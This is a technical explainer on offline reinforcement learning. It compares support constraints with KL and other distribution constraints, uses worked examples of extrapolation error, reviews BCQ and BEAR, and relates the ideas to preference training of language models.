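# Support constraints and distribution constraints in offline reinforcement learning and preference optimisation

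## Learning from recorded data and the danger of unseen actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without letting it try actions out as it learns. This is appealing when trials are expensive or dangerous. A hospital may have years of treatment histories, for example, but no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients to learn from the results. The main difficulty is that the program can come to prefer actions that rarely appear in the record, based on value estimates that the data do not support.

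Some remedies keep the learned behaviour near the recorded behaviour, mainly through two kinds of constraint. A support constraint forbids actions that the data does not cover and allows any of the others. A distribution constraint keeps the probabilities of the learned actions close to those of the behaviour that produced the data. Developers face the same choice between constraints when they train language models on human preferences.

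### States, actions and values

Suppose a program controls the heating in a house. Every hour it reads the *state*, which consists of the time, the room temperature and the weather outside. It then picks an *action*, such as setting the boiler to off, low or high, and receives a *reward*, a single number for that hour, such as comfort minus the cost of fuel. Its rule for picking actions is its *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s.

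An action also affects later hours, since a house that is warm at nine needs less fuel at ten. So the program should maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each hour of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three hours away counts as 7.29 now.

The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If we knew the Q-function of the best policy, we could control the house perfectly by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state. Many methods, including Q-learning, therefore focus on estimating Q. In large problems they use a neural network, which generalises from its training data to estimate values for new situations.

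Ordinary reinforcement learning collects data during training, but the manufacturer may have only a year of logs from a thermostat that the householder worked by hand. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline problem as learning the best policy one can from such a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy*, β, is whatever chose the actions in the log, and it may be unknown, as the householder's habits are.

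The new policy is supposed to do better than the householder, so it must act differently in some situations. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions, and they point out that this is difficult for the usual machine learning methods, which assume that a model will be used on the kind of data it was trained on.

### One Bellman backup

Q-learning improves its estimates through an operation called the *Bellman backup*. For each recorded transition from s to s′, it moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

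target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The first term is a recorded reward, and the second is the network's own estimate of how much reward can be collected from the next state onwards. Using one estimate to build the target for another is called *bootstrapping*.

In an invented example, the log contains an evening when the room was cool at nine, the householder set the boiler to low, the reward was 2, and the room was mild at ten. To update Q for "low at nine", the algorithm takes the recorded reward of 2 and looks up the network's estimates for ten o'clock. The estimates are 4 for off and 5 for low, and both are sound because the log holds many nights of each. The estimate for high is 9, but the householder never ran the boiler on high at ten, so this is a guess, perhaps carried over from cold mornings when high was the right setting. The true value is 1, because the bedrooms would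 overheat. The algorithm uses the highest estimate, so the target becomes 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. With only the recorded actions, it would have been 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The bad estimate for high has therefore made the target 3.6 too high for "low at nine", an action the householder did take.

In the target, r and s′ come from the log, while a′ comes from the policy being trained. The backup therefore evaluates the network only at states in the data, but also at actions outside it. For this reason, Levine and colleagues attribute the trouble during training to unseen actions rather than unseen states.

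Unseen states matter later, when the policy is in use and its choices lead to states the householder never reached. They can harm even a policy that only imitates perfect examples. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on familiar states, the best general bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes for the rest of the run. The bound grows only with Hε if the learner can visit states under its own policy and receive correct labels there.

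*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) gave the error in the example its standard name, *extrapolation error*, and attributes it to three related causes. The first is missing data. The second is that when outcomes are partly random, a few recorded ones can be unrepresentative. The third is that the network fits each transition in proportion to its frequency in the dataset, so it may poorly estimate the value of actions that are rare there but common under the new policy. Reweighting the data can reduce this last problem, but it can't help with actions that don't appear in the data.

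### Why the errors run upwards and spread

Taking the maximum over estimated values tends to produce an overestimate, even if a network's estimates for unseen actions are right on average. If ten unseen actions are each truly worth 5, with independent estimates that are equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the highest estimate has about a 99.9% chance of being 7. Fujimoto and colleagues describe extrapolation error as a source of noise that maximisation turns into a persistent overestimate. A method with a separate policy network has the same weakness, because training pushes that network towards whichever action has the highest estimated value.

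The overestimate then travels. In the heating example, the value of "low at nine" is up to 3.6 too high. If low is the best-rated action at nine, the target for eight o'clock inherits 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 of the error, and the target for seven about 2.9. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this *bootstrapping error* and bound its growth by a recursion:

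ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Here ζₖ is the total error after round k, measured as the distance between the estimated and optimal Q-values. δₖ is the error added in that round, measured as the distance between the network's output and its training target. E is the average over next states. Each round adds new error to the discounted error from earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues expect δₖ to be large for actions outside the data, because training never directly reduces it there.

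The errors need not die out even though γ is below 1, and a toy problem from Fujimoto and colleagues illustrates why. It has two states and two actions, "collect" and "return". Collecting in the first state gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state; nothing else gives a reward. The best policy alternates between collecting in the first state and returning from the second, and the dataset contains only those two transitions. With γ = 0.9, collecting in the first state is worth 5.26 and returning from the second is worth 4.74.

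Fujimoto and colleagues apply an older method, which estimates the value of an action from recorded cases of the same action in similar states. The method estimates both recorded values correctly, but because it has only one case of each action, it also assigns a value of 5.26 to collecting in the second state, where collecting gives no reward. The resulting policy keeps selecting the collect action forever.

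That method at least kept unseen actions out of its targets. If the backup includes them, the value of collecting has to equal 1 plus 0.9 times itself, which gives 10, nearly double the correct value. If a network rated the unseen action at 1.2 times the recorded one, each round would multiply the old estimate by 1.08 and add 1, so the estimates would grow without limit. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that deep Q-learning can produce such unbounded sequences.

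A learner that collects fresh data corrects its overestimates. A controller that overrates the high setting at ten o'clock will try it, overheat the bedrooms, record the poor reward and lower its estimate. Overestimates can even help, because they lead the learner to try actions it knows little about. An offline learner never tries the action, so the false value stays in the network and is used to compute later targets.

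### The failures in experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with DDPG, a widely used method for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. DDPG trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q, and a second, the actor, to output the action that the critic rates highest. The main test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each of three set-ups one DDPG agent gathered data by acting, and another learned from that data without ever acting itself:

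- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, so that the record would be varied. The offline agent then trained on the full record.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time from the same growing record. Only the first agent's actions, with milder noise, went into it.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million transitions for the offline agent.

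In all three experiments, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The wide coverage of the final buffer's data did not prevent this. On expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

The concurrent result is the most informative. The two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data, but the offline agent performed worse in every trial, so neither a poor algorithm nor poor data can explain the gap by itself. The agents differed in their starting networks, and only one of them collected the data. When that agent overestimated the value of an action, it tried the action and the result was soon added to the data, whereas the offline agent's mistakes went untested.

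Overfitting to a small dataset does not appear to explain these failures. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, another actor-critic method, on data from an expert policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative while the estimated Q-values were enormous. Larger datasets did not fix this, as they should have if overfitting were the cause. More data from the same expert adds little about the actions that the expert avoided. Levine and colleagues, who reproduce the same experiment, describe the course of training as "unlearning" because the return rises at first and then drops sharply as the targets become increasingly wrong.

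These experiments used small simulated robots. Standard methods do not always fail offline. Kumar and colleagues found that an unmodified method often did well on data from a random policy, which tries every action and so leaves none out of the data. DDPG also succeeded in two simple tasks where Fujimoto and colleagues gave it 5,000 steps of random behaviour. Levine and colleagues cite a physical robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably.

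The risk therefore depends heavily on how narrow the data is, and data from a skilled operator can be among the riskiest because it contains so few mistakes. These two groups went on to propose BCQ and BEAR, which both keep the policy from choosing actions the data does not cover.

### Prompts, responses and reward models

Much of this also applies to training language models on human preferences. In a common form of that training, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these judgements to fit a *reward model*, a network that assigns a score to any prompt and response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The *reference model* is the language model as it was when this training began. The parts of the two settings correspond as follows.

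| Offline reinforcement learning | Language model trained on preferences |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Whole response |
| Behaviour policy | Reference model |
| Q-function | Learned reward model |

The reference model corresponds only roughly to the behaviour policy, because the responses that people compared may have come from other models. Unlike a robot trained offline, the language model can freely generate new responses during training, but these come without human judgements. Unless the developers collect more comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate to the new responses.

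The larger difference lies in the backup. If a whole response counts as one action and receives one score, there is no next state and no Q(s′, a′) in the target. Errors cannot pass from one estimate to another and build up over rounds, as they do in the Hopper and HalfCheetah experiments. (A conversation scored only at its end is another matter. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sales chatbot, where each reply changes what the customer says next, and there bootstrapping can return.)

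For single responses, the danger comes only from errors in the reward model. These errors still matter because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, just as the maximum of ten noisy estimates tends to be too high. The learned score can then rise while the quality it was meant to measure falls, which is called reward over-optimisation.

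## What each constraint forbids and permits

Both constraints limit which policies an algorithm may choose. A support constraint does this by ruling out individual actions, whereas a distribution constraint rules out whole policies. At realistic settings, neither is simply stricter than the other, because each admits policies that the other rejects. The definitions below concern a single state, so π(a) is short for π(a|s).

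### Support and its threshold

The *support* of β is the set of actions with β(a) > 0. An exact support constraint requires the learned policy π to have π(a) = 0 wherever β(a) = 0. The policy may distribute its probability over the supported actions in any way, including giving all of it to one action.

An exact support constraint often permits too much. An action that β takes once in a million decisions is in the support, but a dataset of 100,000 decisions probably doesn't contain it. If β is a normal distribution over continuous actions, its density is positive everywhere, so the exact constraint permits every action.

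Most definitions therefore use a threshold. The *ε-support* is the set of actions with β(a) > ε, and the constraint becomes

π(a) = 0 wherever β(a) ≤ ε.

Kumar and colleagues state the rule in this form and later write it with β(a) < ε, which makes a difference only for an action whose probability is exactly ε. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold inside the Bellman backup, so the maximum over next actions is taken only over the ε-support. In the heating example, that rules out the high setting at ten o'clock.

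A higher threshold excludes more actions whose values are guesses, but it can also exclude the best action. With ε = 0.01, the constraint forbids a treatment that doctors gave to 0.5% of similar patients, even if all of them recovered.

Since β is usually unknown, some definitions use frequencies in the data instead. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines support this way, with a small threshold. Using frequencies is reasonable when the same states recur many times. But a robot's exact joint positions hardly ever recur, so the one recorded action in a state has frequency 1 and every other action has frequency 0. The constraint then allows only recorded actions. Mao and colleagues call such a restriction a *sample constraint* and treat it as a separate category, because it rules out any generalisation to similar actions.

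Levine and colleagues give a measure of how badly a policy breaks the support constraint:

D_support,ε(π, β) = the sum of π(a) over all actions with β(a) ≤ ε.

The total probability that π puts on poorly covered actions is zero exactly when π obeys the constraint. Enforcing the constraint strictly is often impractical, because it applies separately in every state and there may be infinitely many states. An algorithm can instead penalise this probability. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the separate conditions with one condition on the average behaviour density. Averaging makes the problem solvable but weakens the constraint, since a policy can offset a poorly covered action in one state with common actions in others.

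### Divergences and their direction

A distribution constraint sets a limit D(π, β) ≤ c, where D measures how much the two policies differ and c is the budget. Mao and colleagues call it a density constraint. Many common choices of D are *f-divergences*. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the standard definition is

D_f(π‖β) = Σ β(a) · f(π(a)/β(a)).

The sum runs over actions, and the fraction inside f is the density ratio. (The formula needs an extra convention where β(a) = 0.) The standard form is preferable to the version Levine and colleagues print, which averages f under π instead of β. If π stays inside the support of β, the density ratio averages to 1 under β, so by convexity the average of f under β is at least f(1) = 0, which isn't guaranteed for an average under π.

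Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the KL divergence of π from β:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)).

Choosing f(x) = −ln x gives the KL divergence in the other direction:

KL(β‖π) = Σ β(a) · ln(β(a)/π(a)).

Of the two directions of KL divergence, only KL(π‖β) rules out actions that β never takes. Suppose π gives 10% of its probability to such an action and multiplies β's probabilities for all other actions by 0.9. Then KL(π‖β) is infinite, while KL(β‖π) is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. If π instead drops an action that β does take, KL(β‖π) is infinite and KL(π‖β) is finite. Minimising KL(β‖π) amounts to imitation, because the policy has to reproduce everything in the record. From here on, "KL" without a direction means KL(π‖β).

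*Total variation* and the *Wasserstein distance* give weaker protection. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between π(a) and β(a), so a budget of 0.1 lets a policy put up to 10% of its probability on unseen actions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move through the space of actions to turn one policy into the other. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that any positive Wasserstein budget allows some policy that puts probability outside the support, unless the support already includes every action. A policy can move a little probability a short way across the edge of the support while barely increasing the distance. Later sections cover the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large density ratios more heavily than KL does, and maximum mean discrepancy, which BEAR estimates from samples.

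### What one constraint implies about the other

For a finite set of actions, the relations between KL and support have short proofs.

A finite KL implies that π stays inside the exact support of β. An action with π(a) > 0 and β(a) = 0 adds an infinite term to the sum. The other terms cannot cancel it because x ln(x/y) ≥ −y/e, so they sum to at least −1/e.

If a policy π stays within the ε-support of β, meaning that it only takes actions with β(a) > ε, then KL(π‖β) is below ln(1/ε). Since π(a) is at most 1, the ratio π(a)/β(a) is below 1/ε for every action π takes, and the KL is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under π. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 4.61 nats, and a policy that always takes an action with β(a) just above 0.01 comes close to it.

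A policy can have a small KL from β and still violate the ε-support constraint. For example, a policy that copies β exactly has zero KL from β, so it satisfies every KL budget, but it violates the support constraint if β takes any action with a nonzero probability of ε or less.

When actions are continuous, keeping a policy within the ε-support no longer limits its KL to ln(1/ε), because the policy's density has no upper limit. Suppose β is uniform over boiler settings from 0 to 1, and π is uniform over an interval of width w within that range. The KL is then ln(1/w), which is 4.6 nats for a width of 0.01 and 13.8 nats for a width of one millionth. A deterministic policy picks a single point, which corresponds to a width of zero, so its KL is infinite even if it picks the best-covered setting in the data. Any finite KL budget therefore forbids deterministic policies here.

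The threshold ε also becomes harder to interpret, because a density has units. A density of 0.1 per newton of force is the same as 100 per kilonewton, so a given ε means something different under each, whereas KL doesn't depend on the units.

*ReFORM* (Zhang et al.) compares the constraints using two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. Both have the whole real line as their support, so the exact support constraint always holds, while the KL is μ²/2 and can exceed any budget. The paper concludes that KL is more restrictive than support, which is right for exact support. But the exact constraint also permits a policy centred ten standard deviations from the recorded actions, and the KL of 50 nats is a useful warning that this policy is far from the data. The comparison is less one-sided with an ε-support.

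### A worked example with eleven actions

In this invented example, β gives ten common actions a probability of about 0.1 each and one rare action a probability of 0.000001. Policy A always takes the best common action. Policy B takes the rare action 5% of the time and otherwise copies β.

The KL divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats for policy A and 0.49 nats for policy B. Policy B's value is the sum of 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.000001) = 0.541 from the rare action and 0.95 × ln 0.95 = −0.049 from the common actions.

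| Policy | KL(π‖β) | KL budget of 0.5 nats | ε-support with ε = 0.01 | Probability on poorly covered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: best common action only | 2.30 | Rejected | Admitted | 0 |
| B: 5% on the rare action | 0.49 | Admitted | Rejected | 0.05 |

Policy A's estimated value is probably sound because the action it relies on makes up a tenth of the data. The estimate for policy B depends partly on a guess about the rare action. If the Q-function overrates that action by 100, that estimate is 5 too high, and a Bellman backup passes most of the error to earlier states.

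The KL budget limits the probability of the rare action to about 5.1%, but this limit depends only weakly on how rare the action is. If β took it once in a trillion decisions instead of once in a million, the budget would still allow about 2.2%. The same budget prevents π from putting more than about 49.5% of its probability on the best common action, even if the data leaves no doubt that this action is the best.

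Mao and colleagues prove a general limit on how far a policy under a KL budget can improve on β. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the KL is at most c in every state, the expected return of π exceeds that of β by no more than

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(c/2).

The bound on how much a policy can improve on the behaviour policy β has been used to argue that a distribution constraint ties the learner to the quality of β, even when the data contains optimal behaviour. The direction of the argument is sound, but the bound is too loose to be informative. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5 nats, it allows an improvement of 100, although no policy can have a discounted return above 10. It falls below 10 only when c is under 0.005 nats.

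The KL budget also has an advantage when a policy makes many decisions in a row. If policy A faces ten such decisions, β makes the same ten choices only once in ten billion attempts. Each action is well covered, but the sequence may lead to states that the data hardly contains. Levine and colleagues note that limiting the KL in each state also bounds the shift in the states the policy visits, by a quantity of order c/(1 − γ)², though they call this bound very loose in practice.

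### The best policy under a KL penalty

Algorithms often subtract a KL penalty from the objective instead of enforcing a budget. They then maximise

J(π) = Σ π(a)Q(a) − α · KL(π‖β),

where the weight α sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(a) = β(a) · exp(Q(a)/α) / Z,

where Z = Σ β(a) · exp(Q(a)/α) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange the solution to get Q(a) = α ln(π*(a)/β(a)) + α ln Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the terms in β cancel and leaves

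J(π) = α ln Z − α · KL(π‖π*).

The first part does not depend on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. The policy found for a given α is also the best one within a budget equal to its own KL, so penalties and budgets are largely interchangeable in a single state.

The solution multiplies β(a) by a positive number. If β(a) = 0, then π*(a) = 0 for any finite Q(a), however wrong. With β known exactly, a KL-penalised policy therefore never leaves the exact support, no matter how weak the penalty is. The effect of α shows in the odds between two supported actions:

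π*(a)/π*(b) = β(a)/β(b) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/α).

If Q(a) is the larger value, the exponential grows without limit as α falls to zero, while the ratio of behaviour probabilities stays fixed. All the probability therefore moves to the action in the support with the highest Q, or is split among tied actions in proportion to β. So a sufficiently weak KL penalty has the same effect as an exact support constraint.

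That is reassuring only if Q is accurate for every supported action. In the eleven-action example, suppose the best common action is worth 1 and all the others 0. The table shows the action probabilities under the KL-penalised optimum, first with correct values and then with the rare action's value wrongly estimated as 5.

| Penalty weight α | Best common action, correct Q | Best common action, rare action overrated | Rare action, overrated |
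|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 44.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Weakening the penalty steadily improves the policy if the value estimates are correct. If the rare action's value is overestimated, the policy switches almost completely to that action as α falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The rare action is about 100,000 times less likely under β than the best common action, so it becomes the more likely of the two under the learned policy when its apparent advantage of 4 exceeds α ln 100,000, or about 11.5α. This happens once α falls below about 0.35. An ε-support constraint with ε = 0.01 excludes the rare action however high its estimated value.

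Errors in estimating β cause the same problem. Suppose β never takes the eleventh action, but a network fitted to the data gives it a probability of one in a million. The penalty uses the fitted probability, so the table applies unchanged and the policy can now leave the true support. Zhang and colleagues warn in *ReFORM* that a small α can bring out-of-distribution actions back through estimation errors. A support constraint also depends on an estimate of β, but an error of one in a million does no harm when the threshold is one in a hundred.

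### The case of a uniform behaviour policy

A well-known argument against KL constraints, which Kumar and colleagues made in a brief form and Levine and colleagues later expanded, starts from a behaviour policy that acts at random. Its premises are:

1. If β gives every action the same probability, no action is out of distribution.
2. Offline learning should therefore work very well, and standard methods often do so on such data without any constraint.
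3. A KL constraint stops π from concentrating on a few actions when β is uniform.
4. A policy that cannot concentrate is highly random and therefore highly suboptimal.

Levine and colleagues conclude that a KL constraint is not in general the ideal choice. A support constraint would allow the policy to be deterministic and optimal.

The claim that no action is out of distribution is true of β but not always of the data. With 10,000 possible actions and 500 recorded visits to a state, the data for that state lacks at least 95% of the actions. A fixed threshold also fails here. Each action has probability 0.0001 under β, so an ε-support with ε = 0.01 is empty and the constraint forbids every action. The argument is strongest when there are few actions and plenty of data, in which case an algorithm may need no constraint.

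The claim about concentration is correct for a small budget. When β is uniform over n actions,

KL(π‖β) = ln n − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

H is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how random it is. A KL budget of c therefore requires an entropy of at least ln n − c. With ten actions and a budget of 0.5 nats, the policy can choose the best action at most 49.5% of the time, as before. A budget of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, allows every policy, including deterministic ones.

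The randomness reduces the expected value more when the best action is much better than the others. If the best action is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, a policy at the 0.5-nat limit has an expected value of 0.495. If the other nine are worth 0.95, its expected value is 0.97, close to that of always choosing the best action.

For a uniform β the optimum is proportional to exp(Q/α), and the column for correct values in the table above applies almost exactly. The policy is highly random at α = 1 but nearly deterministic under the weaker penalty of α = 0.1. So the argument doesn't show that a KL penalty must fail on uniform data, only that it fails when its strength doesn't suit the data, for example when it was tuned on narrow expert demonstrations and then applied to random behaviour. Choosing α is difficult because in the offline setting the developer can't try out several policies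 and keep the best one.

Uneven data makes that choice harder. Levine and colleagues reproduce an example in which an agent must walk along a line to a goal, but β usually steps left, away from it. Training with a support constraint finds the best policy in this example, but training with a distribution constraint does not. Suppose β goes left 90% of the time, the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. At a point where stepping right is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, stepping left and then turning back is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48. For the KL-penalised policy to favour the right step here, the difference of 0.11 must exceed α ln 9, so α must be below about 0.05. With a penalty that weak, the policy reaches the goal but has little protection against overrated actions elsewhere.

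The conflict becomes clearer when we split the penalty into two parts:

−α · KL(π‖β) = α · H(π) + α · Σ π(a) ln β(a).

The entropy term rewards randomness. The other term penalises actions that are unlikely under β, which protects against rare, overrated actions. When β is uniform, this penalty is the same for every policy, so only the reward for randomness remains. The uniform-behaviour argument is therefore an objection only to the entropy term.

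In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α for entropy and λ for the behaviour probabilities. The optimum is then proportional to exp(Q(a)/α) · β(a)^(λ/α). Setting λ = α recovers the KL penalty, and a large λ moves the policy towards imitation. They identify λ = 0 with the support constraint, but β then drops out of the formula, so the formula does not exclude unseen actions. The restriction to the support comes from the training step, which draws its actions from the dataset.

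The formula also allows the opposite change, in which α falls to zero while λ stays fixed. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln β(a). This policy is deterministic, and it is optimal when β is uniform and Q is correct, but the λ ln β(a) term still penalises actions that are rare under β.

Keeping some entropy can help, however. *LASER* (Zhang, So et al., 2026) trains a network to turn random noise into actions that imitate β, then trains a policy to choose the noise. As long as the noise stays within its original range, the actions stay approximately within β's support. On a task where agents had to get around a wall, a policy trained this way without an entropy bonus became nearly deterministic, settled on a false peak in the learned Q-function and got stuck. With the bonus, the agents reached the target. Smoothing the Q-function by adding noise to the actions in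 the backup corrected its shape, but the policy still performed poorly.

For a fixed Q-function, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best distribution over the noise is a uniform distribution multiplied by exp(Q/α). If uniform noise makes the network reproduce β exactly, the resulting distribution over actions is β(a) · exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, which is the KL-penalised optimum again. In practice, the two policies differ because this one can only produce actions within the network's range, even when Q overestimates the value of actions outside it.

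## BCQ and BEAR, the first methods to keep a policy within the data

BCQ and BEAR both appeared in 2019 to address the failures described earlier. BCQ generates candidate actions that resemble the recorded ones and picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. BEAR trains a policy in the usual way but constrains its actions to stay near the data. The two groups disagree about what "near" should mean, and BEAR's argument for a support constraint began partly as a criticism of BCQ.

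### Choosing only recorded actions

BCQ stands for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, "batch" being an older word for a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues start with a version for small problems, where a table can hold one Q-value for every state and action. It changes the Bellman backup in one place:

target = r + γ · max over a′ recorded in s′ of Q(s′, a′)

In the heating example, this lowers the target for "low at nine" from 10.1 to 6.5. In the problem with the actions "collect" and "return", the data contains one action per state, so the rule finds the correct values and alternates between the two actions as it should.

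Two theorems support the rule in deterministic problems, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. They concern *batch-constrained* policies, which in each state take only actions that the data contains for that state. By Theorem 2, the value computed from the data is correct for every reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. One record is enough to learn what an action does in a deterministic problem, but the result of an unrecorded action is unknown, so some reward function will make its estimate wrong. A batch-constrained policy exists if the data contains the starting state and at least one action from every non-terminal next state it records. Data recorded as complete runs meets this condition.

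By Theorem 4, the rule also converges to the best batch-constrained policy, given data of this kind and a suitable learning rate. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that this policy will match or beat the behaviour policy from any state in the data. This holds if the data contains every action the behaviour policy might take. If the log happens to miss a fuel-saving action that the householder takes once in 200 evenings, the learned policy can do worse than the householder.

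The guarantees also assume that outcomes are deterministic. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1. If the log contains only one attempt at this action, and that attempt earned 10, the rule values the action at 10 and will choose it over one that always gives 5. Restricting the policy to recorded actions does not correct this error, and only more records of the same action would reduce it.

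### BCQ with neural networks

A table of recorded actions is no use for a robot, whose exact state hardly ever recurs, so the full method uses a model that generates plausible actions. In each state it proceeds as follows:

1. A generative model proposes n actions, with n = 10 in the experiments. The model is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained on the recorded states and actions. One network compresses a recorded action into a few random numbers, and the other reconstructs the action from the state and those numbers. Once trained, the second network can turn fresh random numbers into new actions like the recorded ones.
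2. A perturbation network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ in each component, in whichever direction raises the estimated value.
3. A Q-network scores the adjusted candidates, and BCQ takes the best one.

BCQ clips the random numbers to the range −0.5 to 0.5 so that the candidates stay close to familiar actions. About 62% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall outside this range, so the candidates are probably less varied than the recorded actions.

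The training target uses the same candidates, generated for the next state, but scores them with two Q-networks:

target = r + γ · max over candidates of [λ · (lower estimate) + (1 − λ) · (higher estimate)]

With λ = 0.75, the lower estimate counts three times as much as the higher one. A candidate with estimates of 4 and 8 scores 5, while one with estimates of 5.2 and 5.4 scores 5.25 and is chosen despite its lower average. The two networks tend to disagree most where data is scarce, so this weighting steers the policy away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states, while the choice of candidates only addresses unfamiliar actions.

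The settings n and Φ determine whether BCQ behaves more like imitation or Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes the single action the generative model proposes, which is imitation. As n grows without limit and Φ widens to the full range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, with no protection against overrated actions. Raising n gives BCQ more generated actions to choose from, whereas raising Φ lets it adjust those actions further, without checking whether the results still resemble the data.

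### How BCQ performed

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They used the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation set-ups in which DDPG had failed, and added a fourth with imperfect demonstrations, for which an expert recorded 100,000 transitions while acting at random 30% of the time and with noise added to its other actions. They compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN (a Q-learning method for discrete actions) and two imitation-learning methods.

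BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in all four tasks, and it used the same hyperparameters throughout. It beat every other method in each task except imitation, where behavioural cloning did best. Its value estimates stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and DQN.

The results on imperfect demonstrations are the best evidence that BCQ does more than copy its data. It clearly outperformed the noisy expert, while both imitation and standard reinforcement learning did poorly. Part of this gain came from acting without the random actions that lowered the expert's score. But the imitation policies also acted without added noise, so its absence can't explain the whole gain.

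Larger values of Φ worsened both performance and value estimates on expert data. On the concurrent task with HalfCheetah, slightly different settings made the value estimates unstable after 750,000 or more training steps in some runs. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data. The policy still performed well in those runs, which they attribute to the part of BCQ that resembles imitation.

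They also tried a more direct way of avoiding uncertain actions, by training 4 or 10 Q-networks and having the policy choose actions to which the networks gave similar values. On expert data for Hopper this kept the values stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Apparently, the networks could give similar values to actions that were absent from their training data.

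### The trade-off behind BEAR

Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ too close to imitation. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), starts from the set Π_ε of all policies that satisfy the ε-support constraint.

The backup then looks for the best policy in the set instead of the best action overall:

target = r + γ · max over π in Π of the average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π

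Kumar and colleagues call this a "distribution-constrained" backup. The name is confusing because the set they use restricts a policy's support but not the probabilities within it. The formula and their first theorem apply to any set of policies, including those within a KL limit.

That theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one, on average over starting states:

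shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · [C(Π) · D + ((1 − γ)/γ) · L(Π)]

L(Π) is the cost of the restriction. It is the largest difference that limiting the choice to Π makes to a single backup when the Q-values are correct, so it is zero if Π contains the best policy. D is the error added by one round of training, for whichever policy in Π makes it largest, averaged over the states in the data. (The proof in the appendix gives the term with D an extra factor of 2, which the theorem as stated omits.)

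C(Π) is the *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the data. To compute it, let c(k) be the smallest number such that following policies from Π for k steps never makes a state more than c(k) times as likely as it is in the data. Then

C(Π) = (1 − γ)² · Σ k·γ^(k−1) · c(k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The weights add up to 1, so C(Π) is a weighted average of the c(k). C(Π) is infinite if an allowed policy can reach a state that never occurs under the data distribution.

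Adding policies to Π can only raise C(Π) and lower L(Π). A larger set is therefore more likely to include a good policy, but it also lets in more error. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent should walk from the top left to the bottom left, but the behaviour policy nearly always heads for the bottom right. Unrestricted backups carry large errors from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones. Backups that follow the behaviour policy exactly spread less error, but they estimate the value of going to the wrong corner. A support constraint keeps out most of the error while still allowing the route to the bottom left.

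The second theorem shows that a threshold ε keeps C under control:

C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) · [1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ) · f(ε))]

Here f(ε) is the smallest probability in the data of any state the allowed policies can reach. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and f(ε) = 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 8,900. The definition directly gives a much better limit of 100 for both c(k) and C, because no state can have a probability above 1 and every reachable state has a probability of at least 0.01 in the data.

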